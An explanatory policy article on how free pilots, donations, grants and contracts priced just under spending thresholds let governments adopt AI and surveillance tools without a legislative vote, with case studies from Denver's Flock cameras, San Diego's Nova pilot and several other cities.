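# Public-private partnerships as a route around legislative oversight of state AI

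## What is legislative oversight of government AI, and how can a partnership avoid it?

Legislative oversight is the control that an elected body, such as a parliament, a congress or a city council, exercises over the executive branch through laws, budgets, contract votes, hearings and demands for information. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as the review and supervision of policy that the executive is already carrying out. The wider meaning suits AI better, because much depends on the initial decision to acquire a system.

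US governments get most of their AI from outside suppliers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves. Elected representatives therefore usually learn of a new system when the government buys it. But a city can also accept a system as a gift, try it free for six months or trade data for it, and representatives may then have no purchase to vote on. These arrangements can be legal and even open, but representatives may still first hear of a system after officials have come to depend on it.

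### Where elected members meet a new system

Suppose a police department wants software that searches its camera footage. Legislators could consider the plan when they write a law, set a budget, vote on the contract, hold a hearing or read a later report.

The department needs a new law only if it lacks the legal power to do what the software does. If officers may already collect the footage and search it by hand, they can often search it by machine without seeking further authority. Similarly, under the rules in HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), ministers in Britain's central government may generally do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit.

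An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend public money on a stated purpose. A purpose such as "police technology" can cover many products, so a department with money left for that purpose may not have to go back to the legislature to buy an AI system.

The next step is procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. Most governments set a spending threshold above which a contract needs competition, central review or a vote. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied put every procurement contract before the council, while others could buy without council legislation. Officials can also shorten the process through a sole-source award, which gives a contract to one supplier without competition, or a cooperative purchase (also called piggybacking), which uses a contract that another government has already negotiated.

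Legislators usually hold public hearings when they are considering a bill or voting on a contract. They can also call one on their own initiative, but only about a system they know exists. Some cities have passed surveillance ordinances, which require public notice and a council vote before police acquire or use surveillance technology, regardless of its price.

Later reporting, through accounts and audits, mostly covers money going out. An older edition of the Scottish Government's finance manual required public bodies to report in their annual accounts the gifts they made, and to list separately any above £250,000. They did not have to note gifts they received unless there was a particular reason to bring them to Parliament's attention. Under rules like these, a donated AI system could go unmentioned in the accounts.

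### Why so much depends on money

Four of the five points usually depend on a payment or a new legal power, because legislatures won much of their control over governments by controlling funds. This is known as the power of the purse. According to the National Constitution Center, Congress defines the scope of federal power when it specifies what public money may pay for. This method works as long as the executive cannot act without the legislature's money.

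A US federal agency may not add to its appropriations from outside sources unless a statute allows it. This principle comes from the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which requires officials to deposit in the Treasury any money they receive for the government. The Constitution's Appropriations Clause forbids withdrawals from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, but the Supreme Court has held that the clause does not cover funds until someone deposits them there. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) describes how customs agents in 1845 deposited only 85% of the import duties they collected and kept the rest for expenses. The amount they kept equaled more than a tenth of a typical year's federal revenue. Congress responded in 1849 by passing the forerunner of today's act.

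The principle also covers some indirect payments. In 2017 Congress's audit office found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, had broken the act by arranging for its landlords to pay costs the commission owed. A related law, the Antideficiency Act, bars agencies from spending more than Congress has granted, and federal law also restricts when they can accept voluntary services. Congress can exempt particular agencies from these restrictions, and has often done so by passing laws that let them accept gifts.

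So a US federal agency cannot simply take a company's cash and spend it. The rules apply less clearly to a free software license, because the agency receives no cash and the company doesn't pay a bill the agency owed. States and cities have looser rules on gifts, so the gap in oversight is wider there. *Patriotic Philanthropy?*, by the law professors Lemos and Charles, opens with Baltimore, where in 2016 the police department investigated crimes with images from a plane that filmed the city for up to ten hours a day. Two Texas donors paid the $360,000 cost. If taxpayers had paid, the city's five-member Board of Estimates would have had to approve the deal. According to *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), the company Palantir gave the New Orleans police predictive software for free, and the city council didn't debate or approve it because there was no payment.

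Lemos and Charles (2026) argue in *Reconsidering 'Patriotic Philanthropy' in the Second Trump Administration* that an executive with private backers can select and fund its own projects without the check that annual appropriations provide. They used to find it fairly reassuring that when an elected mayor or president asks for a gift, someone answerable to voters still chooses the project and the donor merely pays. That does answer the worry that donors run the government, but it does little for the separate worry that the executive no longer needs the legislature's consent.

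Even ordinary spending rules can require a review for reasons other than payment. In one city that Johnson and colleagues visited, staff sent every deal with a company through central review, including in-kind donations, because even a donation came with a contract and a description of the work. In Britain, a department may need Treasury consent for a procurement that binds it to contract terms without committing it to any minimum spending, and will generally need consent for a pilot of a new policy that could lead to significant further costs. Officials or ministers carry out these reviews, which can catch a bad deal but do not put it before elected members outside the executive.

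### What a vote is worth in three systems

How much a legislature loses when it misses a vote depends on what it could have done with one.

Denver has a strong-mayor government, in which voters elect the mayor separately from the council and the mayor runs the city's departments. The mayor also sets their contracting rules, as in the City and County of Denver's *Executive Order No. 8* (2025). The council votes on contracts, but a contract it rejects may still go ahead. According to EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against police surveillance, Mayor Mike Johnston extended the city's contract with Flock Safety despite the council's unanimous rejection. The company sells license plate readers, camera systems that record passing vehicles' plates and make them searchable. Denver City Council (2026) has since changed its procedure to require that members receive draft agreements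 before a committee hears them. The change gives members earlier notice but no more power to block a contract.

Congress is also separate from the executive it oversees, and on paper its powers are far stronger. It can refuse funds, attach conditions to them, require reports and issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony. But these powers belong to each chamber and its committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, individual members other than committee chairs cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. They can ask an agency about an AI deal, but the agency can decline to answer. When the president's party controls both chambers, members of the opposition party have the most political reason to ask but cannot compel a reply.

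In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government usually commands a majority in the chamber that is supposed to check it. Members of the House of Commons may cut or reject the government's annual spending requests, known as Estimates, but may not increase them. *Power of the Purse* (Fox, 2019) sets out the procedure. In practice, members approve the requests, because a rejection would cast doubt on whether the government still had the confidence of the House (Fox, 2026, *What to look out for in the House of Commons debates*). Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a research body on Parliament, knew of no modern case in which the Commons had failed to approve the main or supplementary requests by the deadline. Most requests also go through in one bundled motion, under headings so broad that members can rarely connect them to a particular project. Hannah White, director of the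 Institute for Government, a London research group, calls Britain an international outlier in how little chance its representatives get to scrutinize spending.

A free AI deal in Whitehall avoids a parliamentary vote on spending, but the government would almost certainly have won that vote, and the system might never have come up in it. Parliament stands to lose mostly information. Its auditors and Public Accounts Committee can question a department about improper spending, and they have less to start from when a deal involves no spending.

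British rules do normally require Parliament to pass a specific act before the government spends money on delivering a significant new service that ministers intend to last. HM Treasury allows an exception for initiatives that last no more than two years in total, such as a pilot study, or cost no more than £2.75 million a year. Departments need explicit Treasury consent to use the exception and should alert Parliament with a note in the Estimate. They may not treat the two years as a grace period for a service they intend to keep.

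### What counts as a partnership

In public finance, "public-private partnership" usually means that private investors pay for a public project, such as a toll road, and expect a return from fees or government payments. For AI, the term needs a broader meaning: any arrangement, other than an ordinary competitive purchase, in which a private party lets a government use an AI capability or the data or computing power behind one.

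Some of these arrangements cost the government nothing at the start. A pilot is the use of a system in real operations for a limited time, often free and described as a test. An in-kind gift is equipment, software or services instead of money. In a data exchange, a public body may give a company access to its records in return for tools or research. Agencies also get information, usually for a fee, from data brokers, which are companies that collect personal data and sell access to it. This may include information that the agency would otherwise need a court order or a new law to collect.

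Other arrangements involve an unusual contract. Under a token-price license, a company provides a product for a nominal sum. US federal agencies have obtained these licenses through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration negotiates technology deals for the whole government. Other transaction agreements, which are common in defense prototyping, are federal agreements exempt from most procurement rules. For shared infrastructure such as data centers, the parties may start with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how they intend to cooperate that is usually not legally binding.

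Private projects that give the state no capability fall outside this sense. For example, a company that builds a data center solely for its own customers may raise questions about power and water, but it does not give officials a new tool.

All of these arrangements can lead to lock-in, where a government depends on a supplier that is hard to leave, either for technical reasons or because staff are used to the product. Legislators who vote after that point have to decide whether to remove a system already in use, rather than whether to adopt it.

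### Telling an exemption from an evasion

A government AI partnership can go ahead without a legislative vote for several reasons, some innocent and some not. These reasons fall into four categories, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Label | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful exemption used in good faith | A rule exempted the deal, and officials had an ordinary reason to rely on it | The text of the rule, and terms that fit it for as long as the deal lasts |
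| Deal shaped to stay exempt | Officials or a vendor chose the price, length or form so that no vote would follow | Messages, drafts, testimony or a pattern of split purchases linking that choice to the vote |
| Vote without meaningful notice | Members voted but could not reasonably have known what they were approving | The agenda, the staff papers and the record of the meeting |
| Breach of law | Someone broke a binding rule | The rule and the facts, preferably with a finding by a court or an auditor |

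It is sensible to start by assuming that officials use exemptions in good faith, because exemptions have real purposes. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cities use cost thresholds to sort projects by risk. An official who follows such a rule is not evading it, even though dollar value is a poor measure of risk for AI, where a free tool may handle sensitive records.

Intent is the hardest thing to prove. A price just under a threshold looks suspicious, but vendors also set low prices to win customers, and officials like cheap products. The order of events can help establish intent, as it does in Baltimore. According to Lemos and Charles, the donors offered to pay for a trial in any willing US city, and the plane's operator chose Baltimore afterwards. The donors therefore did not devise the offer to get around Baltimore's Board of Estimates. City officials may still have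 welcomed private money because it spared them a vote, but only evidence of what they knew and said could show whether they did. Without such evidence, we can say only that no vote took place and that the reason is unknown.

Some rules make it harder to structure a deal to stay under a spending limit. British departments must compare a project's whole-life cost with their limit, using the upper figure if parts of the contract are optional, so a department cannot avoid the limit by dividing one system into several small purchases.

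Voting without meaningful notice is a different failure, because the formal process did take place. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, traced how federal grants brought surveillance equipment to local police. Seattle's council approved a drone purchase without realizing it. Council member Nick Licata recalled finding the drones on a committee table and learning that members had approved them two years before. In Oakland, the council's review of a center linking the city's surveillance systems lasted two minutes. A short discussion proves little by itself, because councils pass dozens of routine items in a single block. Notice is meaningful if the papers given to members described the technology in words a non-specialist would understand.

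Breach of law needs the most care, partly because it comes in degrees. In Britain, spending outside a department's limits without Treasury consent is "irregular," and the Treasury can approve it afterwards if it would have agreed at the time. If a statute itself requires the consent, spending without it is unlawful, and later approval cannot make it lawful. When a donor pledged $130 million toward military pay during a US government shutdown, Lemos and Charles, two law professors, wrote that the gift seemed to violate the Antideficiency Act. Their argument is serious, but without a ruling or an auditor's finding it supports only the label "alleged breach."

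## Why do purchasing rules let free and cheap AI through?

City employees in the United States can often start using an AI tool, within the rules, without a competition among vendors, a negotiated contract or a council vote. Cities' purchasing rules are often decades old and cover everything from pencils to school buses. The heaviest checks apply to the most expensive purchases, so a free or cheap tool gets little scrutiny, whatever it does.

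Johnson and colleagues give the fullest account of how this works. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed the 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each and asked them to describe an AI purchase from start to finish. They also consulted each city's procurement handbook to check that they understood its spending thresholds.

### The full process and the ways around it

A purchase that goes to open competition usually takes six steps, though not every city takes all of them. Staff plan the purchase by identifying a need. The city then publishes its requirements in a solicitation, and vendors send proposals. Staff review the proposals and pick a winner. The city negotiates a contract with the winner, and staff put the system into use and monitor it. Some cities add a council vote. An earlier version of the study, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), describes much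 the same process in five steps.

The middle steps of procurement take considerable work. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten employees each scored every vendor on several criteria, then met to choose three for live demonstrations. Contract negotiations can settle whether the vendor pays if someone sues the city over a biased system.

Employees who buy with a government-issued payment card, called a purchasing card, skip most of the usual purchasing process. Local rules let staff spend up to a set amount at their own discretion, so they don't have to seek competing bids, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms. One chief data officer's department used its cards to subscribe to "a mountain of stuff." The subscriptions cost too little to need legislation or their own line in the budget.

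A cooperative purchase lets a city buy through another government's contract and skip its own solicitation. Staff often adopt that contract without renegotiating it. A chief information officer explained that state contracts are attractive because the state uses its size to buy cheaply and has already dealt with compliance. But the other government may have signed its contract before anyone was thinking about AI, or for a different use. If the city has since written its own contract terms for AI, the deal often omits them.

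A donation requires no competition because the city isn't choosing among sellers. Employees described AI donated by universities, foundations and companies. A gift may still come with a contract, but procurement departments often did not oversee free technology.

Vendors can also add AI to a product a city already uses. Johnson and colleagues listed this route, alongside donations and free tools, in a 2025 presentation of their findings. Six of their interviewees described trouble disabling AI features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

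A guide for local governments by Roya Pakzad and Cynthia Conti-Cook covers the same problem. The human-rights group Taraaz published it with the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience after interviews with public staff and procurement experts, and announced it in *New Report Released* (2025). Its topics include add-on AI features and master service agreements, which set general terms for later purchases. AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* cites the guide and urges local governments to make accountability conditions legally binding, with the right to void a contract if the vendor can't meet them. A city that has only clicked "accept" on a vendor's terms has no obvious place to add such conditions.

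Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI outside the formal competitive process. They base this on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases. One person with years in technology procurement said the vast majority of their software purchases fell below the threshold for a formal request for proposals.

The sample also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. They started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more, and then asked contacts in each city to suggest colleagues. This snowball sampling tilted the study toward large cities, and ten of the 19 employees worked for cities of more than 500,000 people. The researchers interviewed no vendors or residents. Cities whose staff already know AI-governance researchers are probably more careful than average, so the study may understate how much AI goes unreviewed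 elsewhere. But staff who oversee technology have some reason to emphasize purchases that escape their review.

### Why price is a poor measure of risk

The procurement director who defended thresholds as a way to sort projects by risk could not run a full competition for every subscription. A competition can take months, and no city has the staff to hold that many. For ordinary goods, price is an adequate guide to risk, because a city that buys bad pencils mainly loses the money it spent on them. There is also more to gain from favoritism in larger contracts, and employees said that standardized procedures help prevent corruption.

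The largest losses from a city's use of AI may not be to its budget. An IT leader whom the researchers call Adrian recalled a colleague using a free transcription tool that lacked a proper process for getting people's consent to collect their data. The tool's vendor could have received residents' information or confidential government business and used it to improve its models. Another city ran a $5 generative AI pilot, and no plausible spending threshold would have triggered a review of either tool.

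*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide that came out of the same interviews, explains why AI is riskier than its price suggests. Developers of older software wrote its rules by hand and could, in principle, check them. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers can't fully predict what it will do. People also tend to trust its output more than they should. And employees can use a general-purpose tool for tasks that nobody assessed. For example, an employee who signs up for a free chatbot to draft emails can use the same account to summarize a child-protection file.

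The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, suggests sorting systems by criteria other than price. Eslami and colleagues report that the criteria in its handbook include whether the people affected can opt out and how badly the system could harm them. A writing assistant that corrects grammar could cost the same as an algorithm that decides who gets a public service, but the algorithm needs far more scrutiny.

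Price also depends partly on the vendor's sales strategy. A company may give a system away to win a customer and charge for it later, but the system is no safer while it is free. As AI gets cheaper, a threshold fixed in dollars will exempt increasingly capable tools.

Price is still some guide to risk, because expensive systems tend to be large, and large systems affect more people and are harder to remove. A spending threshold will therefore catch some of the riskiest systems. The risky systems it misses will mostly be free or cheap, and staff may assume that those need little checking.

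### What a city can see below the threshold

Cities differ in how much they know about these small purchases. In Adrian's city, departments such as the police and the public schools have long had a lot of autonomy. When a purchase fell below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, his IT department often learned of it only afterward. An employee could start using a cheap AI tool without telling anyone else in the city government.

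By contrast, the city that sends even in-kind gifts through central review learns of them as they arrive. The difference may be partly due to how officials understand procurement. The US federal definition emphasizes competitive purchasing, while New York City's covers obtaining goods and services whether or not the city pays for them.

When executive branch officials can't easily see what AI their government uses, legislative oversight becomes harder too. One city employee told the researchers that the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had. A council member who asked that employee for a list of AI systems would have received a sincere but wrong answer. Central review at least creates a record that council members can request. Some cities have since added separate AI reviews that apply even to free tools.

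### One tool at three prices

A hypothetical city requires competition for any order above $100,000 and a council vote for any order above $500,000. It doesn't add related orders together, and it has no special rule for gifts. Its police department wants software that searches camera footage, which normally costs $150,000 a year, and plans to use it for four years.

| Check | One contract for $600,000 | Four yearly orders of $150,000 | Free for four years |
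|---|---|---|---|
| Competition among vendors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negotiated contract | Yes | Yes | Only if staff insist on one |
| Council vote on the contract | Yes | No | No |
| Money from the council's budget | $600,000 in total | $150,000 a year, perhaps under a broad heading | None |
| Payments for auditors to examine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surveillance ordinance, if the city has one | Notice and a vote | Notice and a vote | Notice and a vote |

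The software searches the same footage and makes the same mistakes in all three cases. If the city counted the cost over the system's whole life, as British departments must, the yearly orders would go to the council. The free version still would not go to the council, because its total price is zero. Only a rule that ignores price, such as a surveillance ordinance, applies to all three equally.

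The yearly orders don't prove evasion, because a city may want a short contract so it can drop a product that doesn't work. Some of the employees interviewed used short-term contracts to test AI before committing to it. The same doubt applies to real cases, such as a Denver contract priced close to the council's threshold.

Suppose the vendor of the free version starts charging $150,000 in the fifth year. The department would now need money in its budget and would have to hold a competition. The police would have used the software for four years by then, which would give the vendor an advantage. But the council still wouldn't vote on the contract, because $150,000 is also below the $500,000 threshold.

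### Federal grants that make equipment look free

Federal grants can have a similar effect even when a council votes on them. The council is approving money, often for a broad purpose, and may not learn what the police will buy with it. Refusing the grant would save local taxpayers nothing, so members have little reason to look closely.

Crump traced this pattern in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, where none of the laws or regulations behind the grants required local elected officials to take part in the decision. Nationwide, the grants available to local agencies between 2003 and 2014 included $9.9 billion from the State Homeland Security Program and $8.4 billion from the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which serves cities at high risk of terrorism. Few programs recorded how much went to surveillance. One that did, run by the Justice Department, reported that 113 state and local governments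 used its grants for license plate readers in its 2012 program year, and 371 used them for video observation equipment.

In 2008, the Seattle council passed an ordinance that let the police chief accept about $3.6 million to train emergency workers for terrorist attacks but did not mention a drone. In 2010, the police spent about $82,500 of the money on one. Council members found out from the news in 2012, after EFF sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records and the agency released a list of authorized drone operators. The police chief defended the drone as an extension of what patrol officers already did. The chief offered to write a policy for its use but said nothing about bringing the policy to the council.

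Crump thought this drone hardly threatened anyone's liberty. It weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud to spy on people unnoticed. The police had also used federal money for something more powerful, a wireless network that was to carry pictures from 30 new cameras and could potentially track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. After strong public opposition, the mayor ended both programs. In 2013 the council passed an ordinance requiring city agencies to get its approval before deploying surveillance technology.

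An earlier episode in Seattle is better evidence of deliberate avoidance than the drone purchase. The council had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks, but not the cameras themselves. In 2008 the police used other money to install three cameras in Cal Anderson Park without telling the council. Crump cites no message in which an official admitted to avoiding a vote, but the council had already made its objection clear. In the drone case, the council did approve the grant that paid for the purchase, though apparently without meaningful notice.

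Oakland used a federal port-security grant for the center that linked its surveillance systems, and its council reviewed the project for two minutes. *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021) recounts that the public reacted only afterwards, when angry residents protested and filled council meetings until the city largely gutted the center. By then the project had used millions of dollars in federal money, which an informed vote at the start could have saved.

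In San Diego, a regional law enforcement agency built and deployed a facial recognition system with help from a Justice Department grant. Facial recognition can let an officer identify a person from a smartphone photo. According to Crump, the elected representatives who supervised the agency were only dimly aware of the system.

Crump chose these cities because journalists or campaigners had already exposed what happened and many records were available. The cases show how a grant can bring in surveillance technology without local representatives understanding it, but not how often this happens. Congress, an elected body, did approve the money, but largely to fight terrorism, and local police could use the equipment in everyday work. Crump argues that this leaves it unclear who should answer for the choice.

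Grants also tend to cover the start of a project and leave the city to pay for the rest. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a system from Flock Safety, the license plate reader company, including installation and maintenance. After that, EFF reports, the city owed roughly $39,000 a year. If the fee stayed the same, Sumner would have paid about $156,000 over the next four years, more than three times the grant. EFF presents this as a commitment the city never fully vetted, but doesn't describe what Sumner's council knew when it took the grant. A council that saw the five-year cost might reasonably have accepted it. The danger is that members see only the free first year, and the city then gets modest renewal bills for a system the police already rely on.

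Vendors have built their marketing around grant money. Flock and a partner company help police departments find grants for license plate readers and write the applications. This is useful to a small department without a grant writer, but it also means the seller helps write the case for the purchase.

### What vendors tell buyers who ask

A full procurement lets a city question a vendor, but the answers may contain little information. The GovAI Coalition publishes a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors, on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed factsheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees.

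Vendors did best at explaining their product's intended use and limits, for which 16 of the 39 factsheets earned the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images," and another that it collected data by proprietary methods. Twenty-one factsheets contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. None of the figures that vendors did give came from a public test dataset, so a buyer couldn't easily check them or compare two products.

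Vendors had reasons for saying little in the factsheets. The coalition posts them in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors would get anything they wrote to a government agency, either from the registry or through public-records laws. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know what had gone into it. Not every official wanted technical detail, either. One finance specialist cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

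These 39 vendors filled in the form voluntarily or to join the coalition, so they are probably more forthcoming than vendors in general. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked closely with the coalition, advise governments to treat a factsheet as the start of a conversation rather than an evaluation.

Vendors often leave out the most important facts even when asked, so a city that skips the formal process may lose less information than it first appears. But the city also loses its best opportunity to press for better answers or for access to the system, and it may not be able to make up for that later. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of making a dropout-prediction system fairer. All six adjusted the system's results without changing the underlying model, as a college would have to do if the vendor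 controlled it. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favored groups that were already better off. The study covered one college and simulated the vendor's restrictions, so other systems might behave differently.

A city's strongest protection before it buys AI is the ability to refuse. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director, whom they call Rebecca, in a city whose council had adopted a policy requiring AI reviews. She turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities had no authority to refuse products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

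## How do free trials and pilots put AI into use before a vote?

A city can refuse an AI system most easily before anyone there has used it, but a trial often puts the system into use before the council has a say. A vendor offers its product free or at a low price for a limited time, and officials accept without a vote because the price is below the spending threshold or because local rules exempt tests. Staff start using the product in their daily work. The council might get a say only after the trial ends, when the vendor asks for money.

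In many places, according to EFF, police can start a trial without asking anyone outside the department, and often without a policy on how officers may use the product. By the time of a vote, a refusal would take away a tool police already use, and the chief can name suspects it helped to catch. The people it recorded usually don't know it did, so few of them will come to the meeting.

Fort Collins, Colorado, went through most of this sequence with Flock Safety's license plate readers. *Flock ALPR use in the City of Fort Collins*, by the city's police chief and two senior officers (Swoboda, Yeager and McCambridge, 2026), dates the first step to June 2022, when the police signed a memorandum of understanding for a pilot. It let them search other agencies' cameras, although they owned none themselves. When the memorandum expired, Flock told them they would need at least 12 cameras of their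 own to keep searching. They bought a two-year subscription in September 2024, at $48,000 a year, and had 14 cameras in place by February 2026. On what public process had come first, the officers called the agreement an operational decision that city leadership, lawyers and finance staff had reviewed, and mentioned no council vote. The city has since canceled the agreement, according to LOOKOUT's *As Local Governments Rethink Surveillance Tech, Advocates Worry*.

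### Denver's license plate readers

Denver comes closest to the full sequence, though the city paid for its pilot from the start. Police began installing Flock's cameras in May 2024 for what was meant to be an eight-month test. LOOKOUT, a nonprofit news outlet, reports that they did so without public input or a council vote. Denver's threshold for a council vote on a contract is $500,000.

| Date | Agreement | Price | Council vote |
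|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Flock pilot begins, planned for eight months | Paid by the city | None |
| May 5, 2025 | Two-year extension with Flock | $666,000 | Rejected, 12–0 |
| July 7, 2025 | Extension with Flock to October 30 | Up to $498,500 | None |
| October 2025 | Five-month extension with Flock, to March 2026 | Free | None |
| March 31, 2026 | One-year contract with Axon | $150,000 | Approved, 7–6 |

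Denver's city council voted unanimously in May 2025 to reject an extension of the city's license plate reader contract. Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) reports that Mayor Mike Johnston's administration had backed the extension but, on the day of the vote, asked members to oppose it. Denver7's *Denver City Council rejects contract expansion for license plate recognition cameras* printed a statement in which the administration credited the cameras with helping to cut auto theft by 40% in 2024, acknowledged new concerns in the community and promised a task force. The administration also said the city would "continue our pilot of the Flock software."

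The council turned down a two-year commitment, but the cameras stayed on. The police had been using the technology for a year by then, but council member Sarah Parady told Denver7 that this was the first time members had really had a reason to study it.

The next agreement drew the accusations of evasion. Megan Ives (2025), an aide to Parady, wrote in *Denver Flock surveillance update*, an email later published by a campaign website, that the police had signed an extension on July 7 with a maximum payment of $498,500, which is $1,500 below the threshold. Parady's office opposed Flock, but *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*, a Denver Post story carried by Government Technology, also puts the price at just under $500,000. LOOKOUT writes that Johnston made multiple extensions by capping the contract at $498,500, but the other accounts fit a single paid extension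 in July and a free one in October. Camera counts also vary. Flock's chief executive told Parady that 109 were up in July, the city's usual figure is 111, and the July contract covered 114.

The $498,500 was probably a cap on the whole contract since 2024. It would be a strangely high price for less than four months of service, since the rejected deal offered two years for $666,000. If so, the city had only $1,500 left to spend before it needed a vote, and any further extension without one had to be nearly free.

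In October, Johnston announced a free extension with new conditions. Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with a federal agency. Officers could search only for certain crimes, and outside police forces had to promise not to pass data on for immigration enforcement. The city said the cameras had led to 352 arrests and the recovery of 250 stolen vehicles. The Denver Gazette later quoted Johnston as saying the city kept the cameras on because it needed time to re-evaluate the vendor and didn't want to lose access meanwhile.

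Some council members were furious. Flor Alvidrez found out about the extension from the news media, according to Denver7's *Not a pattern I want to see continue*. But Kevin Flynn supported it and thought the new safeguards were good enough. Nine members wrote to the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, asking him not to sign the extension and accusing Mayor Johnston of breaking the city's contracting rules to escape their oversight. O'Brien promised to check whether the city had intentionally split the contract, according to CBS News' *Denver City Council seeks to block Flock cameras contract*. The mayor's office replied that a no-cost extension was within Johnston's authority.

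O'Brien did refuse to sign in February 2026, but on other grounds. CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group* reports that he saw a risk of liability over residents' personal data because 80% of the people with access to it worked outside Denver's Department of Public Safety. The mayor's office replied that the contract took effect when Johnston signed it and that the auditor had no lawful basis for refusing. The cameras kept running until the contract ended.

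It is less clear when that contract began. Weeks after the October announcement, the auditor's office answered a records request from H.C. van Pelt, who writes for the same campaign website, by saying that the city does not release contracts still under negotiation. Van Pelt concluded in *Two Colorado cities abandon Flock oversight* that no contract was in force. The reply does not establish that, but it leaves open whether the $100,000 penalty applied from the day the July agreement ran out.

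The pattern of prices suggests that Denver shaped its deals to avoid needing council approval. The council rejected one price, the next was $1,500 below the threshold for its approval, and the one after that was zero. Johnston's explanation accounts for keeping the cameras on, but he could also have asked the council for a short extension. Still, none of these accounts cites a message in which an official tied the price to the vote, and O'Brien's stated reason for refusing to sign was privacy. The charge that the city broke its contracting rules therefore remains an allegation.

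The vendor may also be partly responsible. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, told LOOKOUT that getting cameras approved without council votes was part of Flock's national strategy. A Flock spokesperson, answering a similar question from another outlet, said the company had no specific strategy because so much depends on the city.

In February 2026 Johnston dropped Flock for Axon, which already supplied the city's body cameras. Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026) lists the terms he announced: Denver would own all the data, Axon would delete it after 21 days unless it was needed for an investigation, and nobody could use it to train AI. The $150,000 contract was far below the threshold for council approval. Johnston sent it to the council anyway because he had told members in October that he would bring them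 a long-term agreement, according to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026).

Denver council members received the Axon contract on March 13, only five days before the committee vote, according to an ACLU statement in The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Several wanted to pass an ordinance on plate readers first, and Parady said the council had been wrong to let Flock expand without its oversight. Flynn thought the contract protected residents better than an ordinance would. The council approved the contract by one vote.

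Through the long dispute, the council and the public got stricter terms and 50 cameras instead of 111. Denver also managed to leave its supplier, Flock, but giving up plate readers altogether would have been much harder. By then the police could report using them in 16 homicide investigations in 2025, more than 40% of the year's total, and the council had to choose between replacing the cameras and going without.

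### The pilot San Diego did not announce

San Diego's police signed a contract for a one-year pilot of another Flock product, Nova, in December 2025. Nova lets officers search many kinds of police records in one place, including 911 calls, video and evidence files. The pilot was free, and the contract set a price of $230,000 a year afterward. The city told neither the council nor its Privacy Advisory Board, which reviews surveillance technology. Board members learned of the contract in April 2026 from a reporter, who had obtained it through a records request for Axios' *Scoop*.

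The city's surveillance ordinance, known as TRUST, requires approval from both the board and the council. Police Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew said Nova was exempt because it analyzed data from technology the city had already approved, and the ordinance allows that. The police did not argue that it was exempt because it was free.

This argument depends entirely on how broad the exemption is. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* gives the ordinance's general definition, which includes software that "analyzes, processes, or shares" information, so Nova would seem to need approval unless an exemption applies. The contract also gave officers "open source intelligence" and data from other police agencies, and it isn't clear that San Diego had approved the technology behind either.

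The city attorney also told the board that the agreement was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for it to review, according to minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). If trials never need review, police could use any surveillance product for a year before the ordinance applied. The mayor's office said officials follow the ordinance when they decide on exemptions, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). But the board never sees the products that officials class as exempt, so it can't challenge those decisions. It has asked the city to tell it about potential contracts.

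McAndrew said the police had never activated Nova and no longer planned to, because they were short of resources. He added that it would not have drawn on license plate data. By his account, San Diego went through the offer and the exemption but never put Nova into daily use. The police could drop Nova without paying, which is one purpose of a trial. They also said they would not have had to tell the public if they had activated it.

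### When payment stops and the system stays

A vendor can keep a product running after its customer has declined to pay, perhaps in the hope that the customer will find money later. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire and alerts officers. EFF reports that the department decided not to fund the system, which cost $90,000 a year and often gave false alarms. The company then provided it free, and the police kept using it. EFF gives no dates and doesn't describe any role for the city council, so the case is not evidence that police defied a vote.

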